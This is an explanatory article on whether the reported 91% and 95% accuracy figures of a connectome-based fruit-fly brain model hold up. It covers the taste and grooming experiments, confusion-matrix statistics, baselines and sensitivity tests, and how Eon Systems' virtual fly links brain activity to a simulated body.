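The water tests are more informative than the sugar comparison because Shiu and colleagues made most of the predictions before doing the experiments. Flies have separate sensory neurons for water, and thirsty flies extend the proboscis when water touches it. When the project began, researchers did not know how much of the sugar route the water signal also uses.

The simulation predicts that the sugar and water pathways share many neurons. When either taste makes MN9 fire at 40 Hz, sugar activates 377 neurons and water activates 391, with 250 activated by both. Shiu and colleagues first imaged Fudog and Zorro, two cell types predicted to respond to water, and both did.

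The result of a comparison can also depend on the fly's condition. In 2022, Shiu and colleagues found that Zorro responded to sugar but not to water in hungry flies. For the later test, they bathed the brain in a concentrated salt solution that imitates thirst, and Zorro then responded to water. Clavicle, another cell type, also responds to water only in this thirst-like state. The model makes the same prediction in either state, so the researchers had to choose the right one for the test.

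The researchers then silenced 11 cell types in flies carrying GtACR1, a channel that suppresses a neuron's activity under green light. They fixed the flies to slides and made them thirsty by keeping them for three hours in a sealed chamber with a drying agent. They touched water to each fly's proboscis three times under the green laser and counted the flies that extended it at least once. Each comparison used 30 to 50 flies.

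The model predicted that silencing six of the cell types would reduce extension and that silencing the other five would not. It was right about five of the six and four of the five. The preprint shows the result for each type:

| Cell types | Predicted effect of silencing | Effect on real flies |
|---|---|---|
| Bract, Clavicle, Rattle, Roundup, Zorro | Less extension to water | Less extension to water |
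| G2N-1 | Less extension to water | No significant change |
| Fudog, Phantom, Tophat, Tulip | No marked change | No significant change |
| Usnea | No marked change | Less extension to water |

This test is more balanced than the sugar comparison because it includes both neurons expected to matter and neurons expected not to. But it covers only 11 cell types, so one more error in either group would noticeably change the result.

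Shiu and colleagues do not offer a specific explanation for G2N-1. One possibility is that the simulated neuron receives too much input from the water-sensing cells, since the real G2N-1 responds to sugar but not water in hungry flies. Calcium imaging cannot show whether this is correct, because Bract and Roundup showed no response to water in the earlier imaging experiments, yet silencing either of them made flies less likely to extend their proboscis to water.

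The researchers think silencing may be the more sensitive test. According to the preprint, imaging can also mislead because researchers have to bathe the brain in artificial body fluid, which changes how thirsty the fly is. A neuron that shows no response under the microscope may therefore still respond in a thirsty fly.

In the model, sugar and water signals also strengthened each other. Shiu and colleagues reported that activating either set of sensory neurons alone at 40 Hz produced almost no firing in MN9, but activating both at 40 Hz produced a strong response. This raised the possibility that sugar-sensing neurons help flies respond to plain water, a behavior researchers had previously linked only to water-sensing neurons.

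Shiu and colleagues silenced the sugar-sensing neurons and found that fewer flies extended the proboscis to water. This result supports a shared pathway, but it is only indirect evidence for the predicted strengthening, because the experiment removed one sense and did not test both together at different levels. Silencing the water-sensing neurons also reduced consumption of dilute sugar, but they note that this result is hard to interpret because those neurons also respond to the sugar solution.

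### Bitter taste

Bitter substances stop flies from feeding, even when sugar is present. In the model, activating bitter-sensing neurons along with sugar-sensing ones reduced the firing of MN9 and of MN6, which helps extend the lip-like end of the proboscis. Researchers had known about the behavior for years, so the model reproduced an established result.

A more specific prediction from the simulation is that the bitter signal blocks feeding close to the motor neurons. Shiu and colleagues had already found evidence for this when they used calcium imaging to compare two neurons along the sugar route. Roundup, which is near the motor neurons, responded much less when they activated bitter-sensing and sugar-sensing neurons together than when they activated sugar-sensing neurons alone. G2N-1, which lies earlier on the route and connects to Roundup, responded equally strongly in both cases.

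In the model, the two tastes also activate almost entirely separate neurons before that point. Shiu and colleagues compared the neurons activated by sugar with those activated by enough bitter input to nearly silence MN9, and found only two in both groups. This fits earlier imaging of nine sugar-responsive cell types, none of which responded to a mixture of bitter compounds.

### A new prediction about taste

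One prediction involved sensory neurons with a receptor called Ir94e. These neurons respond to low salt concentrations and, in virgin females, to contact with male genitals. Earlier research suggested that they help attract flies to mildly salty food, but nobody had described their effect on proboscis extension.

In the model, Ir94e neurons inhibited MN9, as bitter-sensing neurons did, but more weakly. Strong bitter input stopped MN9 from firing even when sugar input was strong, while strong Ir94e input did not. The simulation therefore predicted the rough size of the effect as well as its direction.

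Shiu and colleagues tested both parts on living flies. They let the flies drink their fill of water, so thirst would not make them respond, then offered them a weak sucrose solution (50 millimolar) or one 20 times as concentrated (1 molar). A red laser activated either the bitter-sensing or the Ir94e neurons during the test. Again, the person scoring did not know the flies' genetic type. Each group had 26 to 32 flies.

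With weak sugar, activating either the bitter-sensing neurons or the Ir94e neurons reduced proboscis extension. With strong sugar, only the bitter-sensing neurons suppressed it. The flies' movements matched the model's predictions at both concentrations.

This is better evidence for the model than its success with bitter taste because existing research had suggested the opposite. The model was also useful to biologists here, because the simulation led to an experiment that changed their understanding of a sensory neuron.

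Another research group found an effect in the same direction. *Taste cells expressing Ionotropic Receptor 94e reciprocally impact feeding and egg laying* (Guillemin, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that activating these cells on the tip of the proboscis causes a mild aversion to feeding. The cells respond to certain amino acids, and their activity increases egg laying. The brain model had not predicted egg laying, but the finding helps explain why a fly might have taste neurons that discourage eating without signaling that food is toxic.

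The correct prediction depends on both the wiring and the assumption that glutamate is inhibitory. When Shiu and colleagues made glutamate excitatory in the model, the Ir94e neurons no longer suppressed MN9.

### Antennal grooming

Shiu and colleagues then applied the model to the circuit for antennal grooming, which does not overlap with the feeding circuit. A fly's antennae contain the Johnston's organ, a group of sensory neurons that detect movement of the antennae. Activating some of these neurons makes the fly groom its antennae.

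Earlier experiments had established the main parts of the circuit. The sensory neurons connect to two types of brain neuron, aBN1 and aBN2, which connect to two types of descending neuron, aDN1 and aDN2. Activating any of these four types makes a fly groom, and normal grooming depends at least partly on aBN1 and aBN2.

The researchers specified both the input and the output of this circuit in the model. They activated 147 sensory neurons from the Johnston's organ and used the firing of aDN1 or aDN2 as the sign of grooming. All four known cell types became active. They then activated or silenced each of the 300 neurons that responded most strongly.

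Apart from aDN1 itself, only four neurons could make aDN1 fire. Two were aBN1 and aDN2, and the other two drove it only very weakly, at less than 2 Hz. Only three neurons reduced aDN1's firing by more than 20% when silenced: aBN1, aDN2 and a descending neuron related to aBN2. The model identified most of the known circuit from the whole brain, with few extra candidates.

The match is imperfect because no aBN2 neuron strongly drove aDN1 in the model, although activating aBN2 makes real flies groom. The aBN2 neurons may act through aDN2 instead. Biologists had already described the circuit, so this part of the test shows that the model can reproduce a known result.

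A new experiment tested a less obvious prediction. In the simulation, a group of sensory neurons called JO-CE activated aBN1 strongly, while another group, JO-F, barely activated it. Both groups connect directly to aBN1, JO-CE with 103 synapses and JO-F with 78, so judging by the counts alone, JO-F's effect should be about three-quarters as strong.

Shiu and colleagues activated each group with light in living flies and used calcium imaging to measure the response of aBN1. They tested at least five flies for each group. As the model had predicted, aBN1 responded strongly to JO-CE and not to JO-F.

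A possible explanation from the simulation is that JO-F neurons also activate three other neurons that appear to inhibit aBN1, which would cancel the direct excitation. When the researchers silenced those three neurons in the model, JO-F could activate aBN1. They had not yet tried this in flies.

The successful prediction was about the response of one neuron, aBN1. The new experiment measured that neuron's activity and did not score grooming movements, so the link between the model and visible grooming comes from the earlier behavioral studies. Activating either JO-CE or JO-F makes real flies groom their antennae, so JO-F probably acts through a route that does not depend on strongly activating aBN1.

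### Walking, steering, foraging and flight

None of these 2024 tests measured walking, steering, foraging or flight. In the feeding experiments, the flies were stuck to glass slides and could respond only by moving the proboscis. They did not have to find the sugar, because it was touched to them. The closest comparison to steering was the prediction that the proboscis would curve toward sugar on one side.

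Shiu and colleagues mention a separate walking study in which Sapkal and colleagues used the same brain model. Tasting sugar makes a walking fly stop, so Sapkal's team activated walking neurons and sugar-sensing neurons together in the model and looked for cells that might control the stopping. The model correctly identified neurons that regulate walking. But it simulated only brain activity, not leg movements or the path a fly would take toward food.

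## How were the 95% and 91% figures calculated?

Near the end of their 2024 paper, Shiu and colleagues write that 91% of the 164 model predictions they could test agreed with their experiments. The 95% may come from the paper's activation screen, in which they switched on 106 types of neuron in living flies. The model was right for 95.3% of the screen's results, although the paper does not give an overall score of 95%. Eon has not published a calculation, so this explanation of the 95% is a reconstruction.

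### Three scores for one model

Besides the 91% for all 164 predictions, Shiu and colleagues report 84% for the predictions outside the screen and "greater than 90%" for the screen alone. When they give the 84%, they note that the vast majority of cell types in the screen did not activate the motor neuron MN9. A high score is easier to reach on the screen because nearly all the answers are the same.

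The screen's results fit into a table that statisticians call a confusion matrix:

| | Flies extended the rostrum | Flies did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 | 95 |
| Total | 14 | 92 | 106 |

Accuracy is the share of all predictions that were right. The model was right about 10 cell types that caused extension and 91 that did not, so its accuracy was 101 out of 106, or 95.3%.

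The paper's other two scores, 84% and 91%, are consistent with 101 correct answers in the screen. If the screen accounts for 106 of the 164 predictions, 58 remain. A score of 84% on those 58 means 49 correct answers (84.48%), since 48 would round to 83% and 50 to 86%. Adding the screen's 101 gives 150 out of 164, or 91.46%, which rounds to 91%. A total of 149 would also round to 91%, so these two scores alone would allow either 100 or 101 correct answers in the screen, but the confusion matrix shows that there were 101.

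The 95%, 91% and 84% figures therefore come from the same model and set of experiments, and differ only in which predictions they include. The screen supplies about two-thirds of the 164 predictions, and its 91 correct predictions of "no extension" make up three-fifths of the correct predictions counted in the 91% figure.

### Why the screen is the likeliest source of the 95%

The wording of Eon's claims fits this explanation. Wissner-Gross wrote that the 2024 model predicted "motor behavior" at 95% accuracy, and every prediction in the screen is about a movement. The full set of 164 also includes predictions about whether a neuron responds to a taste, which may be why Eon's homepage described the 91% as a match with the fly's "neural responses". Shiu works for Eon, so the company had easy access to the screen's results and could have calculated the percentage from the four counts.

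The main text and methods of the *Nature* article do not give 95% as the model's accuracy. Nor do those of the May 2023 preprint, in which Shiu and colleagues report the same counts and the same three scores. Both versions list the individual predictions in supplementary tables, and a percentage there could confirm or overturn the reconstruction.

The *Nature* article uses the figure 95% for something else. Shiu and colleagues altered the model's settings and counted how often the altered model made the same prediction as the standard one. In two of the four tests, the predictions matched 95% of the time. This measures agreement between two simulations, which could both be wrong about the fly. The altered models in those two tests were each 88% accurate when compared with real experiments.

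Someone at Eon could have mistaken one of these figures for the model's accuracy, or the company could have run a later comparison and not published it. The screen is the simplest explanation, because it produces the right number and matches Wissner-Gross's description.

The origin of the 91% is much clearer, because Eon's homepage ties it to the *Nature* paper, which gives the same number.

### What a constant guess would score

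Only 14 of the 106 cell types made flies extend the rostrum. Someone who knew nothing about the fly's brain could have predicted "no extension" every time and been right about the other 92, an accuracy of 86.8%. That is the natural baseline for judging the 95.3%.

The model gave nine more correct answers than the constant guess. The two made the same prediction for 95 of the 106 cell types, so the difference comes entirely from the other 11. The model predicted extension for those 11 and was right about ten.

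Several standard measures are less affected by the large number of inactive cell types:

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Model | Always "no extension" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all predictions that were right | 101/106 | 95.3% | 86.8% |
| Precision | Share of predicted extensions that real flies showed | 10/11 | 90.9% | Undefined |
| Recall | Share of real extensions that the model predicted | 10/14 | 71.4% | 0% |
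| Specificity | Share of inactive cell types that the model called inactive | 91/92 | 98.9% | 100% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of recall and specificity | (71.4% + 98.9%)/2 | 85.2% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond what chance would produce | See below | 0.77 | 0 |

Precision and recall matter most to a biologist who wants to use the model to find neurons that control feeding. About nine in ten of the cell types it suggests will control feeding, but it will miss nearly three in ten of the cell types that do. The precision rounds to 91%, which matches the figure for all 164 predictions only by coincidence.

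Cohen's kappa starts from the agreement that two unrelated sets of answers would show. The model predicted extension for 11 of 106 cell types, and flies showed it for 14. If the two were unrelated, they would both say "extension" for (11/106) × (14/106), or 1.4%, of cell types. They would both say "no extension" for (95/106) × (92/106), or 77.8%. The expected agreement is therefore 79.2%. Kappa divides the agreement above this level by the most that was possible:

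κ = (95.3 − 79.2) / (100 − 79.2) = 0.77

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The model achieved about three-quarters of the possible improvement over chance, which is good but less striking than 95%.

The sample is also small. Wilson's method, which Shiu and colleagues use for their own behavioral results, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 89% to 98% for accuracy. The lower end is only about three percentage points above the accuracy of the constant guess. Recall is much less certain, with an interval of 45% to 88%, because only 14 cell types caused extension.

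These intervals reflect chance in which cell types were sampled, but not errors in the fly results. Each strain's result came from batches of ten flies. If activating a cell type makes one fly in ten lift its rostrum, a batch of ten has a 35% chance (0.9^10) of showing no response. Some of the 91 "correct" negatives may be cell types with a weak effect that both the model and the experiment missed. A strain could also be wrongly counted as positive because a single fly happened to move at the right moment.

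One changed result would move the 84% accuracy on the remaining 58 predictions by 1.7 percentage points. Those predictions are also not independent, because some neurons, such as Usnea, appear in several tests. Most results in the sugar comparison were "extension", the reverse of the screen, so always predicting "extension" would have scored well there.

### Are the predictions better than chance?

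Luck cannot explain the screen's result. A random selection of 11 of the 106 cell types would contain on average 1.5 of the 14 that cause extension, and would contain ten or more about once in 3 billion tries.

But random picking is a weak baseline. A biologist with the wiring diagram could rank the cell types by how strongly they connect to MN9, directly or through one intermediate neuron, without simulating anything. Shiu and colleagues discuss earlier methods that trace paths through a connectome, and argue that these are unlikely to identify the neurons that contribute most to a circuit because they measure distance, not activation. They do not report how such a method would have scored on the 106 cell types, so the screen cannot show how much the simulation adds to what the wiring diagram alone would predict.

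Their control with shuffled connection weights tests whether the particular wiring matters at all. Sugar made MN9 fire in only 1 of 100 shuffled runs, but that result covers only one of the 164 predictions. The researchers do not give the shuffled model's accuracy in the screen. If MN9 almost never fired in the shuffled model, that model would have predicted "no extension" nearly every time and scored close to 87% on the same measure that produces the 95%.

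The result of any such control also depends on what the shuffling changes. *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (2026) gives an example from a different kind of test, in which networks based on the fly's wiring competed with randomized ones in simulated evolution. The randomized networks did better at first because the shuffling had also rewired the links between sensory and motor neurons, creating shortcuts. So a random network can fail or succeed for reasons unrelated to the brain's fine structure.

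*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer et al., 2026) used a stricter control for the sugar pathway. The study applied the 2024 model's settings, unchanged, to the connectome of another female fly. Its comparison network kept each neuron's number of connections and its excitatory or inhibitory sign, and changed only which neurons it connected to. Sugar input made MN9 fire at 1.9 Hz with the real wiring, but did not make it fire at any input rate in the rewired network. Bitter input also suppressed the sugar response, as in the 2024 model, lowering MN9's firing rate to 0.76 Hz, or to 0.02 Hz with a stronger bitter signal.

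So the pathway still works in a harder test and in a different animal, but the size of the response differs. In the second connectome, MN9 fired only when the sugar-sensing neurons ran at 200 Hz, and water input alone did not activate it. In the 2024 model, 100 Hz is enough to drive MN9 strongly. The 2024 model's single adjustable number, the weight per synapse, seems to be suited to one particular connectome.

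### How much the score depends on the settings

Shiu and colleagues repeated all 164 predictions with stronger and weaker synapses, and then with stronger and weaker inhibition relative to excitation:

| Change to the model | Same prediction as the standard model | Accuracy against experiments |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91% |
| All synapses 30% weaker | 90.2% | 85% |
| All synapses 30% stronger | 95% | 88% |
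| Inhibition 50% weaker | 95% | 88% |
| Inhibition 50% stronger | 96% | 89% |

The drops are small, so the 91% does not depend on one finely tuned value. This is reassuring because the model applies a rough guess for the weight per synapse to millions of connections. The largest drop came from weakening the synapses, which made the water-sensing neurons much less able to activate MN9.

The test is less strict than it looks, for two reasons. When the researchers changed the synaptic weight, they adjusted the firing of the sensory neurons to compensate, for example by making the sugar-sensing neurons fire faster when synapses were weaker. The 164 predictions also include the screen, where a model whose MN9 never fired would still be right about 92 cell types. These easy predictions keep the total score high, so a fall from 91% to 85% may represent a larger loss among the predictions that were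 hard to get right.

An independent researcher has since tested a modified version of the model against 13 results from the 2024 paper (Asis, 2026, *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*). His version used the newer release of the FlyWire map, ignored connections with fewer than five synapses, and reversed the sign of 44 neurons in the smell system. It reproduced eight results fully and three partly, and failed to reproduce two. One failure probably occurred because leaving out the weak connections reduced the response to faint sugar input, and the other is unexplained.

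Asis also ran five of the 13 tests on the model as Shiu's team had released it, and the model passed four. In the fifth, a motor neuron's firing rate should have changed by no more than 2 Hz but dropped by 5.2 Hz, which is about as much as it varied between repeated runs. These tests show that someone else can largely reproduce the simulation's output. They involved no new flies, so they do not add to the evidence for 91% or 95%.

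#### The firing rate in the screen

The 95.3% applies to simulations in which the chosen neurons fired at 50 Hz. The results that Shiu and colleagues report for two other rates allow a rough comparison, assuming that the model made five correct predictions of extension at 10 Hz and that its ten correct ones did not change at 200 Hz:

| Simulated firing rate | Correct predictions of extension | False alarms | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Kappa |
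|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Hz | 5 | 1 | 90.6% | 83% | 36% | 0.46 |
| 50 Hz | 10 | 1 | 95.3% | 91% | 71% | 0.77 |
| 200 Hz | 10 | 6 | 90.6% | 63% | 71% | 0.61 |

The model's accuracy is the same at 10 Hz and 200 Hz, but its mistakes are very different. At 10 Hz it misses nine of the 14 cell types that matter, and at 200 Hz more than a third of its positive predictions are wrong. Of the three rates, 50 Hz gives the best score on every measure except recall, where it ties with 200 Hz. The choice of 50 Hz is not obviously unfair, since the preprint already used it, but neither version of the paper explains it. "Greater than 90%" is a safer description of the screen than "95%" because it holds at all three rates, while "95%" holds only at 50 Hz.

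#### Tuning and testing on the same motor neuron

Shiu's team used MN9 both to set the weight per synapse and to score the screen. Tuning one number cannot give the model information about which of 106 cell types cause extension, but it can put MN9 in a range where the right inputs make it fire and most others do not. The 95% therefore measures accuracy on the motor neuron where the model was most likely to do well.

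#### The sign of glutamate

The assumption that glutamate always inhibits affects the screen's results more than any of the changes in synaptic strength. Treating glutamate as excitatory produces about 15 false alarms among the 92 inactive cell types. Even if the altered model had caught all 14 active types, it would have been right about only 91 of 106, or 85.8%, which is below the 86.8% for always predicting "no extension".

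Experiments support the inhibitory assumption, so the lower score does not mean that the standard model is wrong. But it does affect what can be concluded about wiring from the 95% figure. With the same neurons and synapse counts, giving one transmitter the wrong sign lowers the score from 95% to below that of the constant guess. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, points out that mistakes in predicting neurotransmitters carry over into the simulated activity.

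## How does the brain model control the virtual body?

The 2024 brain model computes only which neurons fire. To connect it to a body, Eon's team had to decide which neurons an event in the virtual world would activate and which movements the brain's activity would cause. Eon Systems described these choices in its technical post of March 10, 2026. The connectome determines how activity spreads through the brain, and separate software moves the legs.

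### One turn of the loop

The program alternates between brain and body in steps of 15 ms. It first checks what has reached the fly's simulated sense organs and activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model. If the proboscis touches sugar, for example, the program makes sugar-sensing neurons fire. The brain model then computes which other neurons respond. The program reads a few chosen output neurons and converts their activity into simple commands, such as to turn or speed up. Controllers translate these commands into leg movements, and the MuJoCo physics engine moves the body for 15 ms. This slightly changes the fly's position and surroundings, so the program updates the senses and repeats the cycle.

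At the walking controller's default rate of 12 steps a second, each step takes about 83 ms, so the brain model can revise its commands five or six times per step if it updates every 15 ms. But 15 ms is too short to measure a neuron's firing rate well. A neuron firing at 40 Hz produces an average of 0.6 spikes in that time, so readings from single intervals would jump between 0 and 67 Hz. Eon's team presumably smooths the signal over several intervals, but the company does not describe how.

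Eon acknowledges that 15 ms may be too slow for some behaviors, likely including the escape jump. In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) connected two complete fly nervous systems to simulated bodies. He notes that in real flies, the motor neuron for the jump fires about 0.3 ms after the giant fiber, a large descending neuron that triggers escape.

### Which neurons control which actions

The fly in the video depends on a handful of output neurons:

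| Neurons that the program reads | What they control |
|---|---|
| DNa01 and DNa02 | Steering |
| oDN1 | Forward speed |
| Antennal descending neurons, such as aDN1 | Grooming of the antennae |
| MN9 | Feeding |

All except MN9 are descending neurons. Eon's team chose them because earlier experiments on flies had linked each one to its action. The program does not follow the commands farther into the body. Andregg said the team could not trace the real motor neurons because the FlyWire map does not include the body, and that Eon plans to scan a brain and body together.

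Eon Systems compares this arrangement to driving a car. Anyone who knows the positions of the steering wheel, accelerator and brake can predict a lot about where the car will go without simulating each combustion in the engine. Similarly, a few neurons can be enough to steer a fly. A car's steering wheel has a fixed mechanical connection to its wheels, but Eon's team had to decide how sharply the fly turns for a given amount of activity in DNa02. The company says it chose such mappings "somewhat arbitrarily" by hand. It suggests that researchers could improve them by recording from descending neurons in living flies and measuring the movements that follow.

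Someone also has to choose the firing rates for the inputs. In the 2024 brain model, sugar-sensing neurons barely activate MN9 when they fire at 40 Hz but activate it strongly at 100 Hz. The rate chosen to represent a touch of banana therefore strongly affects whether the virtual fly eats.

Whether the virtual fly eats may also depend on which sensory neurons the program activates. Eon says that sugar on the fly's legs or proboscis activates taste inputs in the brain, but does not identify the neurons. Muñoz Arias found that sugar under the feet never made MN9 fire in either of his two connectomes, although real flies do extend the proboscis in response. The routes to MN9 from the leg neurons were longer than those from the proboscis neurons, and 20 to 500 times weaker per cell. If Eon's program responds to sugar on a leg by activating the proboscis's taste neurons, the virtual fly could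 start eating when the leg's own wiring would not make it eat.

### The body

NeuroMechFly comes from Pavan Ramdya's laboratory at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. The researchers encased an adult female fly in resin, scanned it with X-rays, and divided the resulting 3D shape into rigid parts linked by joints (EPFL, *The NeuroMechFly Model*). Eon used the second version, which has simulated eyes, odor sensors and sticky feet (Wang-Chen, Stimpfling and colleagues, 2024, *NeuroMechFly v2*).

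Each of the 87 "joints" is a single axis of rotation, so the joint at the base of a leg, which rotates in three directions, counts as three. The legs have 66 of these axes, the antennae 18 and the neck 3. A controller can drive seven axes in each leg, or 42 in all. The other leg axes are in the feet, which bend passively.

None of the 87 axes is in the proboscis. The published body includes the proboscis's two main segments as solid parts, but Wang-Chen and colleagues had not yet implemented feeding movements, although their software allows users to add them. Eon gives the same total of 87 joints. MN9 is the output researchers have tested most thoroughly against real flies, but the standard body has no joint for it to move. Eon does not explain how MN9's activity produces the eating shown in the video.

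Even with an accurate skeleton, modelers still have to make many choices that can affect how the simulated body moves. Wang-Chen and Ramdya (2026) write in *The embodied brain* that modelers often have to choose actuator gains, which set how strongly the joints respond to commands, because these are hard to measure in animals. When Muñoz Arias tried several kinds of simulated motor and muscle with the same connectomes and the NeuroMechFly walking controller, the fly's speed ranged from about 5 to 14 mm per second.

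### How the virtual fly walks

Eon says it slightly modified NeuroMechFly's existing walking controllers, which were "trained to imitate the walking behavior of the fly". The original controller reproduces real steps, but Wang-Chen and colleagues did not train it in the machine-learning sense. They filmed a female fly walking down a narrow corridor and marked its joint positions by hand in 0.3 seconds of video. They extracted 16 steps and discarded seven in which the leg did not return closely enough to its starting position. They then tried 30 combinations of the remaining steps and kept the one that carried the simulated fly farthest forward with the least sideways drift.

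The controller replays these recorded steps. Each leg has an oscillator, a number that runs through a repeating cycle, and its value determines which moment of the recorded step the leg copies. The six oscillators influence one another so that three legs swing forward while the other three support the body, as in a real fly's tripod gait. Two other rules adjust a leg that slips into a gap or hits an obstacle. The simulated feet stick to the ground while they support the body and release when they swing.

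The brain's commands enter this controller as just two numbers, one for the left legs and one for the right. Stimpfling and Wang-Chen, in *Encapsulating custom code into Gym environments*, describe the rule. If δ is the number for one side, then:

step size = |δ| × recorded step size

direction = forward if δ > 0, otherwise backward

When the number for the left legs is 1.2 and the number for the right legs is 0.2, the left legs take slightly longer steps than the recorded ones and the right legs barely advance, so the fly turns right. The controller converts the two numbers into 42 target joint angles and six on-off signals for the sticky feet. Stimpfling and Wang-Chen call this method a "very simplified model of turning", mainly because real flies don't scale their steps smoothly down to zero.

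Eon has not published the formula that converts the activity of DNa01, DNa02 and oDN1 into commands for its modified controller. Muñoz Arias used the original controller with a different set of neurons, taking forward speed from DNg100 and turning from the difference in activity between the left and right DNa02. His choice of another neuron for forward speed shows how much freedom a modeler has in deciding which neurons control the body.

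Eon's phrase "trained to imitate" is harder to explain. In imitation learning, training adjusts a neural network until the movements it produces match a demonstration. Wang-Chen and Ramdya associate that method with FlyBody, another simulated fly that Eon says it did not use. Eon may have trained something of its own as part of its modifications, or it may have used the phrase loosely to mean replaying recorded steps. Either way, the leg movements come from recordings of real flies, not from the connectome.

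A controller like this can make the virtual fly's behavior look purposeful without any brain model. In one of Wang-Chen and colleagues' demonstrations, the virtual fly reached an attractive odor and avoided two unpleasant ones. A short formula compared the odors on the left and right sides of the head and set the two walking commands.

Including a connectome in a simulation does not guarantee that its wiring guides the fly, either. Muñoz Arias rebuilt a simulation by Minnick's team in which a fly with a complete nervous system searched for food by smell. The steering came from a hand-written rule that slowed the legs on the side with more odor, and the network supplied only one number, a measure of how attractive the odor was. The rebuilt fly reached an average of 22.8 of 32 food sources, compared with 6.2 when he shuffled the connections. But when he fixed that number at the same value for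 both networks, the shuffled network did about as well as the real one (22.9 and 23.5 sources). When he switched off the rule, the fly with the real wiring did no better than a random walk.

This result applies to Minnick's steering rule and not to Eon's, which reads the descending neurons DNa01 and DNa02.

### From dust to grooming

The grooming episode in the video shows how the connectome, the hand-set mappings and the controllers fit together. Eon's description covers the main steps:

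| Step | What does the work |
|---|---|
| Virtual dust builds up on the fly | A rule in the virtual world |
| The dust makes touch-sensitive neurons of the antennae fire | A hand-set mapping |
| Activity spreads through the brain to the antennal descending neurons | The connectome, with the 2024 model's rules for neurons and synapses |
| The program reads those neurons as a command to groom | A hand-set mapping |
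| The forelegs brush the antennae | A controller that, according to Eon, learned by imitation |
| The body moves and touches itself | The physics engine |
| The program updates the senses, and the fly walks on | Probably a rule for removing dust, then the loop as before |

In a real fly, these neurons respond to movement of the antenna. The NeuroMechFly antennae can bend, so a program could in principle calculate how far a speck of dust pushes them and derive the neurons' activity from that. Eon describes a shortcut in which the dust activates the neurons directly.

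The third step uses the connectome. The program activates sensory neurons, and the wiring determines whether the signal reaches aDN1. Shiu and colleagues had already simulated this step in the model without a body. The embodied fly adds the dust before it and the command and leg movements after it.

Eon does not explain what makes the fly stop walking. Activity in the grooming circuit might suppress oDN1 through the brain's connections, in which case the connectome would determine whether the fly walks or grooms. Or the program might give grooming priority whenever aDN1 fires, which could look identical in a video.

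The brain model simulates how the signal gets from the antennal neurons to aDN1, but it does not compute the leg movements that brush the forelegs against the antennae. Wissner-Gross's launch essay, which Human Progress reprinted, attributes the behaviors to "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics", which is a fair description of the signal's path but not of the leg movements.

### What Eon says is missing

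The largest missing part is the ventral nerve cord, which has roughly 15,000 neurons. In a real fly, it carries out the brain's commands and also controls much of the behavior locally. The neuroscientist Rachel Wilson says in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new embodied connectome reveals* that most actions are probably driven by loops within a body part, not directly by the brain's cognitive regions. Eon's fly uses a controller in place of these circuits. Eon Systems calls adding the nerve cord a useful direction for future work.

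Newer connectomes include the nerve cord. Mineault (2026) writes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that this could greatly improve simulations, but that getting an intact connectome to run the full loop from sensation to movement is still a research problem.

When Muñoz Arias connected the leg motor neurons of two complete nervous systems to a simulated body, the joints resisted a push, as a real fly's do. But the simulated fly could not hold itself up or coordinate its six legs, and it tipped over. He had to use the NeuroMechFly controller to make it walk, as Eon had done. The missing nerve cord is therefore only part of the problem. He suggests that synapse counts may be a poor guide to connection strength, and that the simulated body may not respond to forces as a real one does.

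According to Eon, vision also currently has no substantial influence on what its fly does, and the company calls the visual activity somewhat "decorative". NeuroMechFly divides the view of each eye into 721 points, close to the number of units in a real fly's eye. A separate model of the visual system predicts how visual neurons would respond, and Eon's program copies that activity into the matching neurons of the brain model. Some of the flickering brain activity in the video may therefore have almost nothing to do with the movements beside it. Wang-Chen and colleagues had already used the same body and vision models to make one virtual fly chase another, so the limitation lies elsewhere.

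When Eon activates the model's neurons that detect an approaching object, descending neurons involved in escape also become active, but the virtual body has no escape movement to perform. Eon's post lists escape and backward walking among the actions that descending signals can control, but notes that the demonstration shows neither, so the list seems to describe the intended design more than the finished system.

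A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, and Eon reads only a few types. The company has experimented with some others, including the giant fiber, but says the full set is far richer than its interface. Descending neurons also work in groups, and some activate many others when they fire, so treating each one as the trigger for a single behavior leaves out part of the command. The brain model may reproduce some of this group activity because it includes the connections between descending neurons inside the brain, but the program ignores the activity of every descending neuron it does not read.

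The embodied fly also inherits the brain model's limitations, including its inability to learn and its lack of internal states such as hunger and arousal.

### Released code and later versions

As of early December 2026, Eon does not appear to have released the code that links brain and body, or a newer version of the embodied fly. Without the code, outsiders cannot check which sensory neurons the program activates, how strongly it activates them, or how it converts their effects into movement.

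*You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?* describes a hobbyist's attempt to rebuild the system from Eon's post and the public brain code. After about three days, the virtual fly could shuffle forward for five seconds and turn slightly to the left. Grooming was less successful. Stimulating the antennal neurons made the forelegs flail, possibly because the hobbyist's program miscalculated leg positions and collisions.

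The hobbyist's fly walked forward because a neuron called P9 was being stimulated directly, though the hobbyist first thought the taste of sugar was the cause. The hobbyist believes Eon's fly walks for the same reason. Eon names oDN1 as its neuron for forward speed but does not specify what activates it. The fly in the video may therefore be walking because its senses activated the walking circuit, or because the program keeps that circuit switched on.

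## Does the figure describe how the virtual fly behaves?

No published evidence shows that the virtual fly behaves 91% or 95% like a real one. Both figures match tests of the brain model without a body, and as of early December 2026 Eon does not appear to have published any measurements comparing the embodied fly with living flies. Andregg wrote in March that "the uploaded fly has 91% behavior accuracy". The 2024 results would support that claim only if the brain model's score also applied to the behavior of the body it controls.

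### What Eon has reported about the fly's behavior

The numbers in Eon Systems' technical post describe the design, such as how many neurons and joints the system has and how often brain and body exchange information. Eon does not report how many times it ran the simulation, how often the fly reached the banana, how long it groomed, or how its path compared with a real fly's. Part of the description of feeding is in the future tense, as in a plan for an experiment.

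Eon does say that its controller "can produce recognizable behaviors". That is a low bar, since viewers can recognize grooming in a cartoon too.

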